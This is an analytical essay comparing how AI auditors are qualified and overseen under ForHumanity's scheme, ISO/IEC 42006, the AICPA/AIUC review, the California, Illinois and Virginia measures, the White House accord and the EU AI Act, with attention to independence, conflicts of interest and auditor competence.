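Every criterion has a yes-or-no answer, and ForHumanity's *Independent Audit of AI Systems* rules out certifying anyone as partially compliant. ForHumanity's reason is that auditors will presume non-compliance, to be safe, when a criterion is ambiguous. Evidence from other industries suggests that auditors paid by their clients will more often err toward finding compliance. Clear criteria help with both errors by leaving auditors less room to interpret.

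A client has to meet every "shall" criterion, but it can pass a "should" criterion by recording that it declined the recommendation and why it accepted the risk, and a "may" criterion by recording its choice and the pros and cons. The schemes also call for an ethics committee and an algorithm risk committee, but a company can give a committee's duties to one senior officer if the audit report notes the added risk. Two certified systems can therefore differ considerably in how much risk their owners accepted.

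### Applying one criterion

The manual quotes a requirement from ForHumanity's scheme for the UK GDPR, the UK's data protection law. It applies when a controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, gets an AI component from a processor, which handles data on the controller's behalf. The controller must "document that the AAA System component, from the Processor, is certified separately and independently", where "AAA" stands for AI, algorithmic and autonomous.

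Take a bank that uses a vendor's model to score loan applicants. The auditor would start with the bank's diagram of how personal data flows through the lending system and find where the vendor's model sits. The next step is to establish how the vendor built it, because the right certificate depends on that:

- If the vendor used UK residents' personal data and acted as a controller in doing so, the model needs a certificate under the controller scheme.
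- If the vendor built it without such data, the standalone processor scheme applies.
- If the vendor built it with the bank or under contract to it, the integrated processor scheme applies.

The auditor then asks for the certificate and checks that it names this model, comes from the right scheme and is still valid. ForHumanity's certificates normally last 12 months. If the vendor has no certificate, the bank fails this criterion and cannot get its own certificate, even if it meets all the others.

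Two trained auditors would probably reach the same answer here, which is the advantage of the method. But the answer shows only that a document exists, so any assurance that the model treats applicants fairly depends on the quality of the vendor's own audit.

Other criteria call for other evidence, and ForHumanity lists six types: contracts, correspondence, internal records, procedure manuals, public disclosures and physical testing. The certifier may even accept a review of records of past events as physical testing. Much of the audit is therefore document review, as it is under 42006. The ForHumanity certificate does at least concern an identified system, called the target of evaluation. The client sets the target's boundaries, which must not mislead the public.

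### Approval, and a possible conflict of interest

ForHumanity wants governments to approve its criteria and make the audits mandatory. Approval matters particularly in data protection, because under the GDPR a certificate has official standing only if a data protection authority or the European Data Protection Board has approved the criteria behind it. The 2023 manual refers to approval by the UK's Information Commissioner's Office as a future step and names no authority that has approved a scheme. It also allows schemes without approval, and for these ForHumanity decides when changes to the criteria take effect. A buyer should therefore ask whether a regulator has approved the scheme named on a certificate.

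ForHumanity writes the criteria, teaches them, sets the exam, licenses the firms, inspects their work and decides appeals about the criteria. In US financial auditing, separate bodies write the accounting rules, set the accountants' exam and inspect the auditors of public companies.

ForHumanity answers that a different combination of roles is dangerous. It argues in Communications of the ACM that auditors should not write the rules they apply, and that nobody should both advise and audit a client. In 2000, for example, Andersen earned $25 million for auditing Enron and another $27 million for consulting. ForHumanity neither audits nor advises clients. It lets anyone join and comment on its drafts, and it submits the criteria to regulators. Under the manual, national accreditation bodies should also regularly review ForHumanity.

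This deals well with the conflict that ruined Andersen, but it is less convincing about ForHumanity's own income. Candidates pay for certification, and licensed firms owe fees when they earn revenue from the audits, so ForHumanity loses money if it fails many candidates or expels a busy firm. Requirements like the one in the bank example also create demand for its other schemes, since the bank can pass only if its vendor buys a certificate too. Outside review would reduce the problem, but only if accreditation bodies and regulators take up the role ForHumanity has assigned them.

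The ISO system divides these functions among more organizations, but some still overlap. BSI, for example, sells certificates and, as the UK's national standards body, also represents the country in international standards-making.

### Body or person

| | ISO/IEC 42006 | ForHumanity |
|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | A certification body, which then vets its own auditors | An individual, who works for a licensed certification body |
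| What an individual must show | Education, work experience, training and audit practice | Passes in courses and a supervised exam |
| Who oversees the auditor | The certifier, under a national accreditation body | ForHumanity and, where national rules provide for it, an accreditation body |
| What the certificate covers | An organisation's AI management system | An identified AI system, under a particular scheme |
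| Minor failings | The certifier can accept a plan to correct them | No certificate while the client fails any criterion |
| What an auditor who fails risks | Retraining or removal by the certifier, which could itself lose accreditation | Loss of good standing, without which an FHCA cannot issue certificates |

Under the ISO system, penalties fall mainly on the firm. A certifier must periodically observe its auditors at work and review their reports, but 42006 creates no central register from which an individual could be removed, so a poor auditor might move to another certifier. A firm that loses accreditation can still sell certificates wherever no law requires accreditation, and BSI refers to worries about a "wild west" of unaccredited providers.

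ANAB publishes a list of accreditations that certifiers have lost or given up, with reasons. The latest entries, from 2026, are all voluntary, and some followed acquisitions. That could mean certifiers rarely fail, or that those in trouble leave before ANAB removes them.

ForHumanity can oversee individual auditors. It keeps a searchable register of the people it has certified, and it can inspect audit reports and working papers of its choosing, much as the PCAOB does in financial auditing. The manual makes the auditor liable for falsely asserting compliance but sets out no scale of penalties, and ForHumanity lacks the legal powers that let the PCAOB fine a firm.

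### Other credentials, and the accountants' offer

Individuals can also earn credentials tied to the ISO standards. In August 2026 UKAS accredited the training and certification company PECB (2026) to certify people as 42001 lead auditors, so an outside body now checks PECB's certification process. TRECCERT has similar accreditation from ANAB. PECB's announcement refers to people "auditing AI systems", but its *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification Scheme* describes the narrower skill of auditing an AI management system. ISACA, the established professional body that runs the Certified Information Systems Auditor credential, introduced Advanced in AI Audit in 2025 for people who already hold a recognised audit qualification.

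Accountants entered the market as a profession in October 2026. Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched a joint review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. The review combines two existing examinations, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). In SOC 2, accountants evaluate a company's controls over its information systems. AIUC-1 is a security, safety and reliability standard for AI agents.

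AIUC-1 certification assesses the product more directly than 42001 certification does. When KPMG (2026) had one of its own AI platforms certified, the platform underwent more than 900 technical tests, including attempts to slip it malicious instructions and checks for invented facts. AIUC updates the standard every quarter, which suits systems that change quickly, but buyers will need to check which version a certificate refers to.

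AIUC also combines roles. The audit firm Schellman describes AIUC's business as certification, auditing and insurance for AI agents. An insurer that pays when a certified agent causes damage has a good reason to want strict audits, an incentive most certifiers lack. But the insurer also earns more when more customers qualify for cover, so its strictness probably depends on how much of the loss it bears.

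## Who should decide who may audit AI?

ISO/IEC 42006 and ForHumanity's scheme are voluntary. In 2026 several US governments began writing rules about who may audit AI. They have left the decision to a state agency, the accountants' own board or, in two cases, the company that needs the audit.

### California will register auditors without testing them

California's governor signed AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. The enacted text (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2029 to open a public registry of AI auditors. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering.

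A covered audit is one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs to comply with state law. California already requires large developers of the most capable models to publish and follow a safety framework, so an audit of whether a developer's controls match its framework would seem to count.

The April 2025 draft was narrower, covering only audits that a state statute required from an independent third party. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of that draft, *AB 1405* (2025), noted that no such requirement existed yet. The final definition also covers audits that companies choose to buy. But it omits the words "independent third party", so it is unclear whether a company's own compliance team would have to register before reviewing the company's controls. The agency, which can adopt regulations, will probably have to settle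 this.

To register, an auditor pays a fee and submits:

- its name and contact details
- the California laws under which it audits
- any relevant certifications or accreditations it holds
- a description of itself in up to 500 words
- a standard operating procedure, which lists the standards it applies and the basis for any claims that its methods are accurate

The Act requires no exam or minimum experience, and an auditor with no certifications can leave the certifications entry blank. Nor does it direct the agency to judge the auditor's operating procedure. The 2025 draft required the procedure to be detailed enough for an outsider to assess whether the audits followed best practice. The Act omits that requirement and lets auditors redact trade secrets.

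Registration is compulsory, like a licence, but it records information about auditors without testing their competence. The Act requires a registered firm to staff each audit with people who together have the necessary knowledge and skills, although nobody checks this beforehand. The agency may later add professional standards on competence and independence, so the registry could become more demanding without a new law.

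The independence rules forbid auditors from examining their own work or auditing a client in which they have an interest that would impair their objectivity. A reasonable fee does not count as such an interest, so clients will continue to choose and pay their auditors.

The final Act has weaker rules on moving between auditor and client than the 2025 draft did. Under the draft, an auditor could not take a job with a client for 12 months after the audit, and could not audit a company that had employed the auditor in the previous 12 months. The Act only bars individuals from seeking or accepting a job with the client while they are working on the audit, so an auditor could apply as soon as the audit ends. The 12-month wait before an audit now applies only to people who had material responsibility for the matter under audit. A developer's former head of safety testing would have to wait, but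 a former sales manager would not. This second change seems sensible, but the first is harder to defend, since an auditor who hopes for a job with the client has a reason to please it long before anyone discusses one.

### Accountants get their own route

Licensed accountants and accounting firms must register too, but the Act treats them as meeting its rules on independence and report contents if they follow their profession's existing standards. These include the American Institute of CPAs' code of conduct and attestation standards. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the Act, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its own procedures and reports back.

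There is a fair case for exempting accountants, because they already have rules on conflicts of interest and a board that can discipline them, and few other AI auditors have either. But the exemption covers the whole list of professional duties, including the duty to staff an audit competently and any standards the agency adds later. As the Act is worded, if the agency later required auditors to show that they can test a model, accountants who complied with their own profession's standards might not have to. Those standards require competence, but accountants developed them for other kinds of work.

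For everyone else, the agency may investigate when it receives a complaint. A violation is grounds for removal from the registry and referral to the state's Attorney General, after the auditor has had a chance to correct or contest it. The Act provides for no fines and no routine inspections like those the PCAOB carries out in financial auditing.

Complaints may be rare, because a client with a lenient report has no reason to object and outsiders will usually not have seen it. The auditor gives its report to the client, and the Act does not require either of them to publish it. The people best placed to complain are the auditor's own staff, whom the Act protects from retaliation. Those protections are probably among the more useful parts of the Act, since the agency will depend on complaints. A coalition of industry groups including TechNet opposed the protections, arguing that they duplicate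 existing law.

Registered auditors must display their registration number in all advertising for covered audits. The agency must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement by the state, but customers will presumably see the advertisements more often than the website.

### California's test of expertise is optional

SB 813, signed on the same day, does provide for a test of competence. Accounts of it differ because the bill changed so much. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) preserves the earlier versions. At first, the Attorney General would have approved private certifiers, and a developer with a certificate would have had a defence against lawsuits over harm caused by its AI. A later draft reduced the defence to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a plaintiff could rebut. The next version dropped this protection and created a state commission, which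 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee said would write both minimum compliance standards and more advanced safety standards for audits. The final text has no commission, although the summary printed above it in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) still describes one.

Under the final Act, the Government Operations Agency can designate an auditor as an independent verification organization (IVO) if the auditor has demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must publish its criteria by 1 January 2028. Applicants must document their qualifications and their proposed benchmarks and methods. The agency must consider, at a minimum, whether applicants can assess risk, have enough technical staff, manage conflicts of interest, and are free of control by the companies they assess. An IVO may charge those companies market rates, but the fee may not depend on the result.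 The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, for example after a misleading report or a lapse in cybersecurity.

Much depends on how demanding the criteria are. The working groups that advise the agency must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Those engineers know the systems well, but their employers will be the IVOs' customers and might prefer easy criteria.

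The Act does not require any company to hire an IVO, and without the liability shield companies have less reason to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit performed to a standard identified under the Act is relevant but not conclusive. The shield would have created demand for certificates, but it would also have rewarded developers for finding the most lenient certifier, so dropping it was probably wise. As a result, California will test auditors only for an optional designation. A buyer in 2029 should ask whether an auditor is designated or only registered.

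### Illinois requires the audit and lets the developer choose

Illinois began by requiring audits rather than by deciding who may perform them. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois was the third state to regulate large AI developers, after California and New York, and went further by requiring an independent audit every year. The governor signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026.

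The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first meets these criteria, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the developer has published an adequate framework for managing catastrophic risks and follows it, which makes this a governance audit in Mökander's terms.

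The Act requires an auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. These rules are more specific than New York City's requirement for an "independent auditor". But the Act doesn't name an exam, accreditation or list that would show competence, and it requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from financial auditing that has no settled meaning for AI.

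In practice the developer will decide which auditors are competent. If a developer fails to have the required audit, the Attorney General can sue it for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A court might then have to rule on an auditor's qualifications. The penalty for a first violation is at most 0.2 percent of a covered developer's revenue, and the Act contains no penalty for the auditor.

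Illinois does better on access and publication. The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can make the auditor read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking, which protects secrets but makes it harder for a second auditor to check the first one's work. The report must list the people who worked on the audit and describe its methods, and the lead auditor must sign it. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. Other experts will therefore be able to judge at least some of the work, which they cannot count on in California.

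### Virginia commissions a study, and the White House sets a deadline

According to the Virginia Public Access Project (2026), Virginia's HB 797 as introduced would have had IVOs apply to the state's information technology agency for a licence, with an advisory board to help license and audit them. The version that passed, Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026), instead orders the commission to study whether to create a framework for IVOs. The commission has to examine licensing only if it recommends a framework. Its report was due on 1 November 2026.

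Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes the IVO model, celebrated Virginia as the first state to advance the idea in legislation and pointed to votes of 84–14 and 40–0. Those votes are weak evidence of support for licensing, since a legislator who opposed licensing could still vote to study it.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026 that calls for internal controls, internal monitoring, outside audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that it is meant to be "morally binding" and leaves room for later legislation.

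Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the accord for not defining who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She argues that two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent review of auditors' work, with accreditation where appropriate. Her description of the gap is persuasive because New York's hiring audits have already varied in this way. Her remedy deserves more caution because her firm, Schellman, already sells the kind of accredited AI assurance she recommends and would gain from such rules.

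Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the six companies have since agreed to each hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027. Some auditors may start work before there are standards for them to check, and they have no deadline for finishing. They will also start a year before the first Illinois audits and two years before California's registry has to open, so the qualifications the six companies accept this month may well become the norm.

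The European Union gives the decision to national governments. Under its AI Act, an authority in each member state assesses firms that want to check high-risk AI systems, and those that pass become "notified bodies". They must show competence and independence and normally carry liability insurance, and they can lose the status. The rules for designating them have applied since August 2025. Notified bodies will check only some high-risk systems, because for most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including hiring, the provider checks its own system.

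| Route | What the auditor must show | Who judges it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 1405 | Contact details, methods, any credentials held | Nobody in advance; the agency can act on complaints | Compulsory for covered audits from January 2029 |
| California, SB 813 | Expertise in AI risk, technical staff, independence | The Government Operations Agency | Optional; criteria due by January 2028 |
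| Illinois, SB 315 | "Demonstrated competence", no financial interest | The developer, unless the Attorney General sues | Annual audits from January 2028 |
| White House accord | Nothing defined, according to Desai | The developer | Voluntary; auditors hired by the end of 2026 |
| EU notified bodies | Competence, independence, usually insurance | A national authority | Compulsory for some high-risk systems |

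### Is it too early to certify anyone?

The Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies, opposed AB 1405. In a letter quoted by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, it called AI auditing immature, with no comprehensive standards for audits, no robust framework for auditors' professional conduct and too few resources. The group mainly objected to a separate bill that would have required outside audits of private companies' systems, and it preferred impact assessments. It represents companies that would have to undergo the audits, so it also has an interest in the outcome.

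Its three complaints support different conclusions. A lack of rules on professional conduct is a reason to write some, which AB 1405 partly does. TechEquity Action, a supporter of the bill, similarly argued that a new field needs structure to grow. Oakland Privacy, another supporter, expected many companies to need risk assessments soon and thought a registry would help them find someone to do the work. It would, but its use is limited if companies can't tell which of the listed auditors are good.

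The lack of standards is the more serious problem. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", so where no standard exists, they have nothing fixed to audit against. An exam would have the same problem. This is a good reason not to certify people yet as able to find any danger in a new model, but a weaker reason not to certify narrower skills, such as calculating an impact ratio.

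In a 2024 report, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommended that auditors working without agreed standards disclose their methods, so that others can evaluate the auditors. It expected certification of auditors to follow. Illinois comes closer to this recommendation than California, because it requires auditors to describe their methods in a report that the developer must publish, with redactions.

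Britain is starting with individual auditors because technical standards for AI assurance are still developing. In September 2025 the government published a roadmap for third-party AI assurance that compared three options: certifying professionals, certifying audit processes and accrediting firms. It preferred to work towards certifying professionals because the other two options depend more heavily on those standards. The first steps are a voluntary code of ethics and a framework of the skills an auditor needs. The advantage of this order is that the profession must agree on what its members should know before anyone sells a credential, but a code of ethics will not do much to help an auditor whose client can hire someone else.

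### Who could be shut out?

Entry rules can also keep out good auditors, as research on accountants' education requirements suggests. California's form should be easy to complete, and SB 813 expressly counts universities and non-profits among possible auditors. The fee might be a bigger obstacle. California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports the agency's estimate that the July 2025 version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If 100 auditors registered and their fees had to cover the lower figure, each would pay $50,000 a year. A large accounting firm could pay that, but a small non-profit probably could not. The legislature could avoid the problem by paying part of the cost or basing fees on each auditor's size, and the final version may cost less.

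Illinois also favours larger firms by letting a firm qualify with contracted experts in frontier safety. A big accounting firm can hire the experts it lacks, but a small group of researchers who know the models well may find it harder to show that they can follow auditing standards and work under a developer's security rules.

Civil society groups worry that California's ban could cover their work, because it applies to anyone who conducts a covered audit, whether or not a client is paying. Testing a public chatbot from the outside probably does not count, because a covered audit examines internal controls. But if a non-profit used leaked documents to assess whether a developer's controls comply with state law, the developer's lawyers could argue that the group had carried out an unregistered audit. The agency could remove this doubt by exempting journalists, researchers and public interest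 groups in its regulations. An exemption would not give these groups access to AI systems, however. None of the four US measures gives outsiders a right to examine a system, and in Illinois only the auditor chosen by the developer gets one.

### Fragmentation

Levi and colleagues call the state laws an "emerging patchwork". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues instead that California, New York and Illinois have in effect created a national standard. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* agrees that the three laws are nearly identical in their definitions, requirements and enforcement. It adds that OpenAI has endorsed the approach and calls it "reverse federalism".

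The laws agree on most of what developers have to do, as the optimists say, but they have much less in common on auditors. A firm that audits a large developer in 2029 and reports on its compliance in both states would have to register in California, where nobody would test its competence. For Illinois, it would need "demonstrated competence", but no official body decides what that means. Neither state would recognize the other's approval.

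Both states have tried to limit duplication. SB 813 directs the agency to accept existing audits where they meet substantially similar requirements. Illinois will let developers follow a federal regime instead of its own if the federal one includes audits that are at least as strict. No such federal law exists yet, though the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a discussion draft from June, has a part on independent verification.

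In the meantime, Illinois could create a simpler link by issuing guidance that it regards designation as a California IVO as good evidence of competence. Developers would then have a reason to hire IVOs, which SB 813 does not give them, and Illinois would have a public test without having to build one. But California's criteria are due on the day the Illinois audit requirement begins, so developers will probably have to choose their first auditors before California has designated anyone.
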